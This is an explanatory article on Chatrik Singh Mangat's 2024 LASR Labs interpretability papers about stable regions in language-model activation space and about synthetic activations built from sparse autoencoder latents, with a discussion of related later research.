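# Chatrik Singh Mangat's interpretability research: stable regions in language models and activations built from sparse autoencoder latents

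## What did Chatrik Singh Mangat work on, and what was the project meant to find out?

Chatrik Singh Mangat co-authored two September 2024 papers on language models. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Mangat worked on them as a participant in LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs), a programme in which small teams carry out a supervised research project. One paper is about how a model's output changes as researchers gradually move one of its internal vectors. The other is about sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking such vectors into parts, and tests whether vectors built from those parts behave like the ones the model computes itself.

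### Two papers from one summer

Chatrik Singh Mangat co-wrote two 2024 papers on the internal vectors, or activations, of language models. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* reports that a model's output barely changes while an internal vector stays within a region and changes sharply at the region's edge. Jett Janiak is the first author, and a footnote marks Jacek Karwowski and Mangat as equal contributors. The other authors are Giorgi Giglemiani, Nora Petrova and Stefan Heimersheim. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* reports that vectors assembled from sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents came close to the model's own in one test and fell short in another. Giglemiani, Petrova and Mangat share equal credit on that paper, followed by Janiak and Heimersheim.

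The programme ran for twelve weeks, from 1 July to 20 September 2024. According to the call for applicants, *Apply to LASR Labs*, participants would spend the first week assessing about a dozen possible projects, then join teams of four and spend eleven weeks writing and submitting a paper. Janiak, Giglemiani, Petrova and Mangat all give LASR Labs as their affiliation, and Karwowski was at the University of Oxford. Heimersheim, the supervisor, worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation with desks in the same London office. He has since moved to the research organisation FAR.AI and then to Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's page *Stefan Heimersheim*. *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open* lists him among the programme's current and past supervisors.

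Both papers were accepted to workshops at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference, as were the programme's other three papers that year, according to *LASR Labs Summer 2025 applications are open*. The stable-regions paper has two titles. The team posted it as a preprint on 25 September 2024 and revised it until 18 November. The conference lists it as *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute*, with a more cautious abstract that twice describes the experiments as preliminary. The other paper kept its title, but the workshop listing gives the authors in a different order, so it can also appear under Petrova, Giglemiani and colleagues.

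Mangat's only public statements about the work are two posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Both are written as "we", on behalf of the team. In the post on sparse autoencoders, the team explained that researchers increasingly rely on them and so need to check that they capture abstractions the model actually uses. The team was more guarded in the post on stable regions. It believed that studying the regions could improve the understanding of neural networks, but described the usefulness of that understanding for safety as "an active topic of discussion".

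In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) describe "mounting concern" that much interpretability work has had no practical impact, and propose judging the field by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions outside it. Mangat's own published record appears to end with the two papers. Others have continued the work. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025), for example, looks for the mechanism behind the flat areas.

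### The residual stream and how to interfere with it

The models in these experiments are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector (a list of numbers), which starts as a stored entry for the token. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Patterns and Messages* (McCormick, 2025) describes the output vector as the starting vector plus everything added by attention, which carries information between positions, and by the network's neurons.

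Here, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position. Heimersheim began with GPT-2 small, a version of OpenAI's 2019 model. It has twelve layers, and each of its activations consists of 768 numbers, which makes it a point in 768-dimensional space. A real activation is one the model produces when it processes actual text.

Suppose a researcher adds a small disturbance δ to an activation x near the start of the network. Without the disturbance, the final activation is x plus the updates from all the later layers. If those updates stayed the same, the final activation would move by exactly δ. But each update depends on the layer's input, so the later layers may amplify the disturbance or cancel part of it.

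Researchers measure that response with activation patching. They run the model on a prompt, replace the activation at a chosen layer and position with another vector, and let the remaining layers compute from the replacement. They then compare the result with an undisturbed run to find the effect of the change. In both of Mangat's papers, the patch is near the start of the network and only at the last token position, where the model predicts the next token. The replacement can be any vector with the right number of dimensions, including one that no text would produce.

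### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers want to read an activation as a list of features, such as "this text is in French" or "a quotation has just opened". A common hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in more features by using directions that overlap slightly. Because of the overlap, a feature that is present also registers faintly along the directions of absent features. This interference is tolerable as long as only a few features are present at a time.

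A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to undo this packing. It has a dictionary of entries called latents, each with its own direction, and typically has many times more latents than the space has dimensions. To encode an activation, the SAE multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights and sets negative results to zero, which gives one strength per latent. To decode, it multiplies each latent's direction by its strength, then adds the results and a fixed offset. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing the original activation accurately and for keeping most strengths at zero. Heimersheim gives rough figures of 100 active latents out of 20,000.

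A made-up case in three dimensions, with a dictionary of five latents and no offset, shows the arithmetic. Say the encoder returns the strengths 6, 5, 2, 0 and 0. The decoder then computes

6 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (7.2, 4.6, 4.0).

If the model's own activation was (7.3, 4.5, 4.0), the SAE has missed it by (0.1, −0.1, 0), which is the reconstruction error. The example also contains interference. Measuring the sum along the first latent's direction gives 7.2, although that latent's strength is 6. The extra 1.2 comes from the third latent, which overlaps with the first. (Overlaps in a real dictionary are mostly much smaller.)

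A researcher can write down a different list of strengths, say 0, 5, 0, 6 and 2, and decode it into a synthetic activation. If latents were independent building blocks, the model should process the synthetic activation from almost any plausible list much as it does a real one.

Such a test is attractive because nobody knows the "true features" of a language model, so nobody can compare a dictionary with them directly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) names this as a key difficulty in improving SAEs. Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a dictionary has found them, since many different dictionaries might add up to nearly the same vectors. Observing how the rest of the model responds is a more direct check on whether the latents are related to its computation.

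### The GPT-2 experiments that came first

The LASR project began with Heimersheim and Mendel's July 2024 forum post, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. Heimersheim ran the experiments and wrote the text, with ideas and advice from Jake Mendel, and announced that he would pursue the proposal with a LASR team over the following three months. The post started from theoretical work on how a network could compute with features in superposition. In toy models of such computation, interference builds up from layer to layer unless something suppresses it. A real network that relies on superposition should therefore have some form of error correction, with later layers removing small, meaningless disturbances.

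Heimersheim and Mendel derived two predictions. The first is that a real activation should sit on an activation plateau, a surrounding region in which small changes have little effect on the output. The second is that moving from a real activation towards another real activation should change the output earlier than moving towards a random point.

A numerical example illustrates the reasoning behind the second prediction. In 768 dimensions, a push of length 10 in a random direction has a typical component of 10 divided by the square root of 768, or about 0.36, along any one latent. The difference between two real activations is more concentrated. Heimersheim estimates that it consists of a couple of hundred features, some switching on and others off. A push of the same length spread evenly over 200 directions at right angles has a component of about 0.7 along each. If the later layers suppressed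 components below 0.5, they would remove the first push and let the second through. The threshold and the even spread are made up for illustration.

For the tests, Heimersheim fed GPT-2 small ten-token snippets of web text and patched the activations at the last position just before the second layer. He moved the activations in two ways, along a straight line and along an arc that kept the vector's length constant. He mostly measured the effect by KL divergence, which measures how far apart the model's next-token probabilities were before and after the change and is zero when they are the same.

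Heimersheim drew random activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, so that they had the same centre and the same spread in each direction. Real activations do not fill their space evenly, and directions drawn without accounting for this had far less effect on the output than any others, so almost anything would have looked special compared with them.

He tested for plateaus by pushing real and random activations in random directions. The predictions hardly changed from a real starting point until the vector had turned by about 40 degrees, but began to change immediately from a random one. This is the more robust of the two results, though Heimersheim conceded that it might show little more than that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

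To test the second prediction, Mangat started every run from a real activation and varied only the direction. In the examples he plotted, moving toward another real activation always changed the output earlier than moving toward a random one. When he reduced each run to a single number, the point at which the KL divergence passed 0.5, the two groups were still distinguishable, but less clearly than the curves had suggested. As a control, he disturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, and the difference between the two kinds of direction disappeared, so the effect probably doesn't arise only in the last step, when the model converts an activation into probabilities. Readers of the post debated whether error correction was needed to explain these results.

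In September 2024 Heimersheim added a note to the post saying he was less confident in the second result because of a study he had done with Daniel Lee. In that study, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), they constructed a new kind of random direction that does not depend on the starting activation. An earlier finding that SAE reconstruction errors disturb the model abnormally strongly did not hold up against this baseline. Heimersheim thought similar baseline effects might largely explain the gap between real and random directions in his own plots. The LASR team was finishing its work that month, and its SAE paper uses the July post's method of drawing random directions.

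Another open question was whether a random push spreads thinly over many features, as the explanation for plateaus assumes. When Heimersheim ran random directions through an SAE's encoder, the number of active latents ranged from 10 to 20,000 and was most often around 30. He was unsure whether the encoder was the right tool for testing this.

Heimersheim wanted the LASR project to provide a check on SAEs that did not depend on a dataset. Researchers train an SAE on activations collected from a large body of text, usually similar to the text the model itself learned from. He worried that the SAE might pick up a concept because it is frequent in that text, whether or not the model uses it. The latents would then describe the training data, and an explanation built on them would be an "interpretability illusion". Plateaus and sensitive directions are properties of the model's own computation,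 so if activations built from latents showed both, that would be evidence that the latents also matter to the computation in later layers. He also hoped, more speculatively, that the directions in which the model is most sensitive might be its features, which would let researchers find them from a single prompt without training an SAE. A first search found that the model was more sensitive in a direction towards a real activation than in the mixtures around it, but the search compared that direction with only two random alternatives in a space of 768 dimensions.

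The SAE paper still used GPT-2 small and addressed the first of these hopes. It built whole activations out of latents, whereas the July post had proposed adding or removing a few. The stable-regions paper studied the plateaus in newer models with up to seven billion parameters, and replaced the random points with a path from one real prompt to another.

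## How does a model's output change between two prompts, and what do training and size do to it?

In the stable-regions experiment, the team mixed the activations of two prompts in varying proportions and recorded the model's output for each mixture. In trained models, the output typically changed slowly near either prompt and sharply somewhere in between. Models with random weights showed almost no sharp change. The change became sharper during training and was sharper in larger models, though some of the difference between sizes may come from the number of layers.

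### From one prompt to the other

Janiak and colleagues first run the model on two prompts and record the activation after the first layer at the last token of each. Call these vectors A and B. They then run the model on the first prompt again, but patch in the mixture

A + α(B − A)

and let the remaining layers compute from it. At α = 0 the mixture is A itself, at α = 0.3 it is 70% A and 30% B, and at α = 1 it is B. They do this for 50 evenly spaced values of α.

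The output here is the activation after the last layer, before the model converts it into probabilities. If F(X) is the output when X is patched into the run on the first prompt, the distance from the undisturbed run is

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖.

The bars stand for straight-line (L2) distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two vectors' entries. Dividing this distance by d(1) gives the relative output distance, which is 0 at the start of the path and 1 at the end.

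The maximum slope is the slope of that curve at its steepest point. The curve and α both go from 0 to 1, so the average slope is always 1. A straight line therefore has a maximum slope of 1, and any other curve has a higher one. Fifty points make 49 steps, so each step adds about 2% of the total change on a straight line, and about a fifth where the slope is 10. In Qwen2-0.5B, the smallest model in the study, the maximum slope was below 1.2 for some pairs of prompts and above 10 for others.

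Because the average slope is fixed, the measure shows how the change is distributed along the path, not how large it is. A steeper curve could mean that the output changes less inside the regions or that it changes more at the edge between them. Suppose the output moves 5 units inside each of two regions and 10 units at the edge, always directly away from its starting point. The edge then accounts for half of the change. That share rises to five sixths if the movement inside each region falls to 1 unit, or if the jump at the edge grows to 50 units.

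A flat stretch at the far end of the path is also weaker evidence than one at the start, where a small d means that the output has hardly moved. Near the end, the output could keep changing while staying the same distance from where it began. As a check, the team tracked the difference between the scores of the two prompts' top predictions for three hand-picked pairs, and this difference followed much the same curve.

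The earlier tokens always come from the first prompt. If the prompts differ only in their last token, patching in B reproduces the run on the second prompt. If they are unrelated, as in the experiments on size and training, the later layers combine B with the first prompt's context, so d(1) only approximates the distance between the model's outputs on the two prompts.

Mixing also shortens vectors. Unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions tend to be nearly at right angles, and the midpoint between two vectors of equal length at right angles is 29% shorter than either. Janiak and colleagues expected most mixtures to stay close to the usual length because the space has so many dimensions. The shortening does not seem to cause the jumps, however. In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim followed an arc that avoids unusually short vectors and still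 found jumps in GPT-2 Large.

### Why the team did not compare probabilities

Earlier studies of how sensitive models are to such changes had mostly used KL divergence, which compares next-token probabilities. Giglemiani and colleagues found that KL divergence produced a step-like curve even when they moved an activation in a straight line just before its conversion into probabilities, with no layers left to create a step. They suspected that the logarithm in KL divergence caused the step, or possibly softmax, the function that turns the model's scores into probabilities.

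A made-up model with only two possible next tokens shows how this can happen. Along the path, the first token's score falls steadily from 5 points above the second's to 5 points below. Softmax gives the first token a probability of 99% at the start, 92% a quarter of the way along, 50% at the middle, 8% at three quarters and 1% at the end. The scores change evenly, but most of the change in probability happens in the middle half of the path. After the first quarter, KL divergence has reached only about 1% of its final value, so the start looks like a plateau.

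Measuring L2 distance between activations avoids this distortion and makes the plateaus look less flat. In GPT-2 small, Giglemiani and colleagues observed that the curve before the jump was a straight line whose slope varied from case to case, so the output in a "stable" region still changes, but slowly.

The choice of layer could matter too. Janiak and colleagues took their measurements at the last layer of the residual stream, which *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) avoids because activations there are known to behave atypically.

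### Larger models and longer training

To go beyond hand-picked examples, the team sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from a dataset of English Project Gutenberg books. They tested the OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. All five models have openly available weights.

For each model, they plotted the median relative output distance at every α and the median of the pairs' maximum slopes. In both families, larger models had curves that looked sharper and higher median maximum slopes. The paper does not list the slopes' numerical values.

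The team then repeated the experiment on versions of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B saved at different stages of training. With random weights, the curves were close to straight lines. They became sharper as the models were trained on more text, and this levelled off earlier in the 1B model than in the 7B model.

An untrained OLMo-7B has the same layers as the trained one, and the team measured both in the same way, but the untrained model's curves are straight. The architecture and the L2 distance are therefore not enough to produce a jump, which must depend partly on something the model learns.

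Later work on a newer OLMo model is consistent with these results. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated how tiny disturbances to real activations pass through all the layers of OLMo 3 7B. They summarised the result as an effective number of directions, which is low when a few directions dominate the response. This number fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards. In a trained Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 7, out of 4,096 dimensions. A trained model thus responds mainly to a small set of learned directions. The calculation covers only tiny disturbances, so it can't show whether there is an edge further away.

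More training may not always sharpen boundaries. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained very small transformers on an artificial language with four categories of token. M tokens were always followed by N tokens, and P tokens by Q tokens. They then moved an artificial token in a straight line from the centre of the M tokens to the centre of the P tokens and recorded which category the model predicted next.

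In their largest model, with four layers and 128 dimensions, a boundary between the two predictions had formed by training step 300. By step 76,000 the boundary was damaged, and it later disappeared as the model memorised more of its training examples. By the end of the 500,000 steps, the model no longer predicted N even at the centre of the M tokens. In the smallest model, which they trained for only 5,000 steps, the boundary remained stable.

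Wang and colleagues measured probabilities, so softmax may have exaggerated the sharpness of their boundaries, but it would not explain why one boundary vanished. Janiak and colleagues report no such decline in OLMo. Wang and colleagues trained their largest model repeatedly on a few thousand short sequences, which is very different from how OLMo was trained.

### New regions or sharper edges?

The median can rise even if no individual boundary gets sharper. For example, if 40% of the pairs cross a boundary and have a maximum slope of 10, while the rest have a maximum slope of 1.2, the median is 1.2. If the model develops more regions, so that 60% of the pairs cross a boundary of the same sharpness, the median becomes 10.

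Janiak and colleagues recognised this ambiguity, noting that models might develop additional regions or that the edges of existing ones might become more defined. They also noted that the jumps might move closer to the same value of α, which would sharpen the median curve without changing the maximum slopes.

To look more closely, they drew coloured maps of flat slices through activation space. Three real activations, A, B and C, define each slice. Every point in it is

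X = A + α(B − A) + β(C − P),

where P is the point nearest to C on the line through A and B. Changing α moves X parallel to that line, and changing β moves it at right angles. Both run from −0.25 to 1.25, so the map extends a little beyond the three activations.

The model processes each point X three times, once in the context of each prompt. The team measures how far each output is from that prompt's undisturbed output, divides by the largest distance in the slice, and subtracts the results from 1 to get the strengths of red, green and blue. For example, if the distances from the outputs for A, B and C are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 of their maximum values, the strengths are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, and the point is mostly red. Stable regions appear as patches of solid colour, with quick changes of colour at their boundaries.

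The slices show OLMo-7B after 0, 50, 251, 796 and 2,750 billion tokens of training. The colours blend smoothly at first, then form separate patches whose borders grow sharper. In some of the additional slices, a region seems to split in two, especially clearly in one of them.

The maps support both explanations but don't show how much each contributes. A slice covers only two of OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions, so what looks like a region splitting may be a neighbouring region expanding into the slice from outside. To measure each contribution, researchers could follow individual prompt pairs through training and count how many straight curves acquire a jump and how many existing jumps become steeper.

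In a comment under the team's LessWrong post, Janiak said he believed both that predictions within a region become more similar and that existing regions split. He suggested that the first change could be a form of error correction, and that the second could reflect more capable models detecting subtler differences between prompts. Neither the slopes nor the slices test these hypotheses directly.

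Janiak's first process, in which regions become more uniform inside, is hard to distinguish from edges becoming sharper. The curve's average slope is fixed at 1, so if the curve flattens within the regions, it must steepen elsewhere.

The comparison of sizes also provides some evidence for splitting. The curves for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less in larger Qwen2 models, and the team suggested that these models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, more of the 1,000 pairs would cross a boundary in a larger model, which alone could raise the median slope.

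*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) looks for separate regions by another method, following simple curves of activations through a model's layers. It reports that the layers draw activations into distinct basins, and that natural activations differ in this respect from artificial ones with a similar distribution.

### Is it size or depth?

OLMo-7B has more layers than OLMo-1B as well as more parameters. It has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16, so patching after the first layer leaves 31 later layers in OLMo-7B and 15 in OLMo-1B. Shinkle and Heimersheim later found in GPT-2 Large that jumps become sharper as the number of layers between the patch and the measurement increases. A deeper model could therefore produce a steeper curve even if each of its layers sharpened the jump no more than a layer of the smaller model does.

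The team's own data contain a hint of this effect. When they patched Qwen2-1.5B after the seventh layer instead of the first, the curves were smoother, though they still had a clear jump near the middle. The model was the same size in both tests, but six fewer layers processed the mixture. (Activations after the seventh layer also hold different information, so depth may not be the only reason.)

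Qwen2 offers a better comparison because its 1.5B and 7B versions both have 28 layers. A steeper slope in the larger one therefore can't be due to extra layers. Janiak and colleagues report that sharpness increased with size in both families, but they do not discuss this pair separately. The 0.5B version has 24 layers, so differences between it and the larger versions could be partly due to the number of layers.

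Even the matched pair differs in a second way, since Qwen2-1.5B uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn final vectors into predictions, while Qwen2-7B uses a separate matrix for each. The two OLMo models differ in the same way. This could affect the final activations, where the team measured distance. The evidence that size has an effect is therefore suggestive, and it comes from very few models. The evidence that training has an effect is stronger, because the architecture stays the same from one checkpoint to the next.

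Janiak and colleagues used the phrase "more compute" in the workshop version's title to cover both size and training. They tested only a few fairly small models and mostly patched after a single layer.

They also saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models. The notable exception was Gemma, Google's family of open models, which they did not explain. Fernando and Guitchounts found that a later version, Gemma 4 E4B, concentrates tiny disturbances into about six effective directions, much as Llama does. That makes it less likely that Gemma models in general lack the learned insensitivity seen in other models, but it doesn't show whether Gemma 4 E4B has sharp boundaries between prompts.

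## Do stable regions correspond to meanings, and what produces them?

The evidence that stable regions group prompts by meaning is weak. It comes from six hand-picked pairs of prompts and a larger comparison that mostly shows an effect of the last token. Researchers know more about how the regions arise. In GPT-2 Large, the flat stretches and sharp edges depend on the neurons in each layer and build up over many layers. Researchers still dispute whether those neurons are correcting errors caused by superposition.

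### Six hand-picked pairs

Janiak and colleagues suspected that prompts with similar meanings tend to share a stable region. They tested this in Qwen2-0.5B with three pairs of similar prompts and three pairs of dissimilar ones, where the prompts in each pair differed only in the last token. In one similar pair, "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of" was followed by "mist" or "dust", and in one dissimilar pair, "The house at the end of the street was" was followed by "very" or "in".

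The curves were nearly straight for similar pairs, but for dissimilar pairs they had a flat stretch, a jump and another flat stretch. The team concluded that two similar prompts probably lie in the same region, and that two dissimilar prompts lie in different ones.

The labels are debatable, though. One pair labelled "dissimilar" is "And then she picked up the phone to call her" and the same sentence ending in "him". The two mean almost the same thing, but the model's top prediction is "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him". The regions may therefore group prompts by what the model is about to predict rather than by meaning. That would be less surprising, because a stable region is by definition an area in which the output hardly changes. A claim about meaning needs a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on the model's output, such as people's ratings of the prompts.

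### Same meaning or same token?

The team also looked at prompt pairs from the Project Gutenberg books, again in Qwen2-0.5B. Pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, and pairs with a maximum slope above 10 had different ones. The team presents this as quantitative evidence that the regions are related to meaning.

But two prompts can share a last token and little else. One low-slope pair consists of "003:006 And when the", from a Bible verse, and "a year since, how much I am in the". In all the paper's low-slope examples, the shared token is a common word such as "the" or "and", a punctuation mark or a line break.

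A simpler explanation for the straight curves may be that the paired activations start close together. The team patched the activations after the first layer, where an activation probably still depends heavily on its own token, so two prompts with the same last token would have similar activations there. Any smooth function looks nearly straight over a short enough path. Comparing pairs whose activations are equally far apart would show whether sharing a token matters apart from this distance.

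The steep curves have a similar problem. In 13 of the 20 high-slope examples, one prompt ends in a line break and the other doesn't. The text that can follow a line break is very different from the text that can follow a word in the middle of a sentence, so many of the sharpest jumps may reflect the layout of the books.

The hand-picked similar pairs are better evidence in one respect, since "mist" and "dust" are different tokens and still gave a nearly straight curve. The evidence that stable regions correspond to meanings therefore comes largely from three pairs in the smallest model. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, so their regions may follow broad similarities of meaning less closely.

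### What a straight curve can mean

The team takes a straight curve in a trained model as a sign that two prompts share a region, and in an untrained model as a sign that there are no regions. Both readings may be right, but the curve alone isn't enough to distinguish them, because dividing by d(1) removes the information about how far the output moved.

Suppose that crossing a boundary in some model typically moves the output by 40 units. If the outputs for "dust" and "mist" are only 4 units apart, a straight curve is consistent with the two sharing a region. If they are 40 units apart, a straight curve means that the output drifted steadily from one prediction to a very different one, with no stable region on the way. The relative output distance rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 in both cases, so comparing d(1) for the similar and dissimilar pairs would be a simple check.

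A stable region is an area with sharp edges, and it may contain many real activations. An activation plateau surrounds a single activation, so showing that two prompts each have a plateau doesn't show that they share a region.

### Polytopes as units of meaning

Before the LASR project, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed another way to divide activation space. It starts with networks whose neurons use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and its threshold cuts the space in two. Together, these cuts divide the space into polytopes. Within each polytope the same neurons are on, so the network acts as a single linear function plus a fixed offset.

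A made-up layer with one input and two neurons shows how this relates to plateaus:

g(x) = 2 × ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.75).

Below 0.25 both neurons are off and the output is 0. Between 0.25 and 0.75 only the first is on, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Above 0.75 both are on and their increases cancel, so the output stays at 1. The layer has three polytopes, which form two plateaus with a slope of 2 between them.

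If the output is fed into a second, identical layer, the slope in the middle doubles to 4, and the final output stays at 0 until x reaches 0.375. The second layer also adds two boundaries, at 0.375 and 0.625, so each plateau covers two polytopes. A third layer would raise the slope to 8 and the number of polytopes per plateau to three.

Black and colleagues proposed that a feature is "a group of nearby polytopes that implement similar transformations", not that each polytope has its own meaning. Real networks have vast numbers of polytopes, and two neighbouring ones differ by only one neuron, so the network usually treats inputs from both in much the same way. Such a group is close to what Janiak and colleagues call a stable region.

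Black and colleagues tested the link between regions and meaning in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They measured the density of boundaries between two images' activations by counting the neurons whose on/off state differed and dividing by the distance between the activations. Boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network. In GPT-2 small, they clustered tokens by their on/off patterns alone, and one cluster contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

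But boundary density is only a partial guide to meaning. When Black and colleagues lengthened an activation vector without changing its direction, the classifier often switched classes in places with few boundaries.

Both teams' findings are compatible with the view that a single polytope is too small to be a unit of meaning, but that places where many polytope boundaries lie close together may still separate meanings. A preprint of the stable-regions paper states that polytopes "do not correspond to semantic differences", which is too strong given these results.

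### How many polytopes does a region contain?

Janiak and colleagues argued that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. To check this in Qwen2-0.5B, they counted the gates in the last layer that were positive for one prompt of a pair and negative for the other. These gates control how much of each neuron's signal passes through. Typically hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates changed sign, although the path between the prompts seemed to cross only one region boundary.

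This is a rough proxy for the number of polytopes. It covers one of the model's 24 layers, and it misses any gate that changes sign and then changes back along the way. Both omissions make the count too low, and the team calls it a "weak lower bound" on the number of boundaries crossed. Qwen2's gates also open and close smoothly, so the model has no exact polytopes. (Black and colleagues suggest extending the idea to "soft" polytopes for such networks.)

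More seriously, the count compares only the two ends of the path. If nearly all the gates changed sign at the jump, the path would have crossed very few of the last layer's boundaries inside either region. The count would then be weak evidence of how many polytopes a region contains.

In later work on GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim recorded which neurons had a positive output at each step along a path. They counted the changes since the previous step and divided by how far the input to the neurons had moved. In most layers, this density of changes had a medium-sized peak at the edge of the plateau. A pair of prompts without plateaus showed no such peak.

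Neurons therefore switch more densely at the edges of stable regions, but they also switch elsewhere, which supports the view that a region contains many polytopes. The denser switching at the edges also agrees with Black and colleagues' finding that polytope boundaries are denser between images of different classes. The stable-region and polytope accounts are compatible if many polytope boundaries lie close together at the edge of a stable region.

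### Which part of the model makes the plateaus?

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately with a large set of neurons. Shinkle and Heimersheim tested which of the two produces stable regions. They moved an activation along a path between two prompts as usual, but fixed the output of either every attention block or every MLP at its average over the path, so that only the other part could respond to the change.

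Freezing attention made little difference to the curves, while freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus. The plateaus also remained in a version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation, an operation that rescales activations before each part processes them. Its developers made that version by removing the normalisation from an ordinary GPT-2 Large, so a model that never had it might work differently.

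The edge builds up across layers, with earlier layers sharpening it somewhat more than later ones. Shinkle and Heimersheim calculated how strongly each MLP's output responds to small changes in its input, and found that the response peaked at the same place on the path as the jump. They suggest that these peaks multiply together from layer to layer, much as the slope in the made-up example goes from 2 to 4 to 8. Points on either side of the edge move towards the activations of the two prompts, so fewer points remain near the middle in later layers.

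The freezing experiment is stronger evidence than the matching peaks, because it intervenes in the computation. It shows that plateaus in this model require the MLPs to respond to the input. But it covers one model and concentrates on a few example pairs, and it doesn't explain why training produces MLPs that behave this way.

### Are the neurons correcting errors?

One possible reason comes from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), the theoretical work behind the LASR project. In its models, each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), but interference in superposition shifts the value the network reads slightly away from 0 or 1.

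They first show that a single layer can combine such features, for example by computing whether two are both present. But the results also contain interference, and the next layer uses them as input. If an error of 0.01 doubled at every layer, it would reach 0.64 after six layers, and the network could no longer distinguish present features from absent ones.

Hänni and colleagues solve this by adding an error-correction layer after each layer of computation. It takes in features with a little interference and returns them with much less. They prove that, with these extra layers, a network of width d can compute with roughly d^1.5 features through many layers, ignoring slowly growing factors, provided that only a few features are present at a time.

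The made-up layer above does something similar for a single feature, turning 0.1 into 0 and 0.9 into 1. A network that makes many such corrections should have plateaus, but Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 only "weak evidence" for an error-correcting mechanism. Their proofs concern simplified networks without attention, and they acknowledge that their view of computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

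Lawrence Chan, one of that paper's four authors, objected in a comment under Stefan Heimersheim's July 2024 post. He argued that plateaus should appear in any model that behaves correctly and stores information along directions, with or without superposition, because many slightly different inputs call for the same answer. For example, a model might see the same exam question after different sets of worked examples. Its activations would differ a little, but its output can't change much if it answers correctly. Training doesn't require this consistency far from real activations.

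Chan made a similar point about sensitive directions, arguing that even without superposition, a push along a direction the model reads should have more effect than a push in a random direction. Chan therefore saw the results mainly as a check that the measurements worked.

Heimersheim agreed that the results could not show whether a model uses superposition. But he replied that Chan had explained why a model should be insensitive to small changes without explaining the mechanism. He thought some form of error correction was still needed, though not necessarily the kind in the theory.

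Chan's objection holds for superposition, because the made-up layer has plateaus even though it stores one feature in one dimension, with nothing to interfere with it. Shinkle and Heimersheim's work traces the plateaus to the MLPs, which supplies part of the "how" that Heimersheim asked for, but it doesn't show that the MLPs are removing interference. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* directly tests a more specific prediction, that models treat disturbances along feature directions differently from other disturbances.

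### Barriers between real activations

Heimersheim had worried that his plateaus might show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual activations. In 2026, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues compared real and artificial activations more closely in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, using three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

They drew a circle centred on the origin through the directions of two activations, so that every point on it had the same length. They then passed the points through a block of layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in Llama, and measured how fast the output moved as they went round the circle. The layers are pushing nearby activations together relative to their surroundings where the output moves slowly, and pulling them apart where it moves quickly. The researchers call a place where the output moves slowly an attracting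 basin.

They typically found a barrier between two real activations, meaning that the output changed slowly near each activation and quickly in between. They then repeated the test with the kind of random activation used in Heimersheim's experiments, and with activations made by shuffling each coordinate separately among the real ones. Pairs of these artificial activations generally lay in the same basin, with no barrier between them.

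To measure the difference, the researchers took 128 new pairs of real activations and tried to distinguish them from artificial pairs by barrier height alone. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC ranged from 0.938 to 0.984 against random activations and from 0.980 to 0.996 against shuffled ones.

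These results differ from those in GPT-2 small, where a real activation had a plateau and a random one did not. In the newer models, random activations also lie in a basin, and the speed at a single activation doesn't show whether it is real. Real activations differ from random ones in the barrier between one activation and another. The experiments used different models, layers and measures of change, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the newer ones suggest that a flat neighbourhood alone doesn't reliably identify a real activation.

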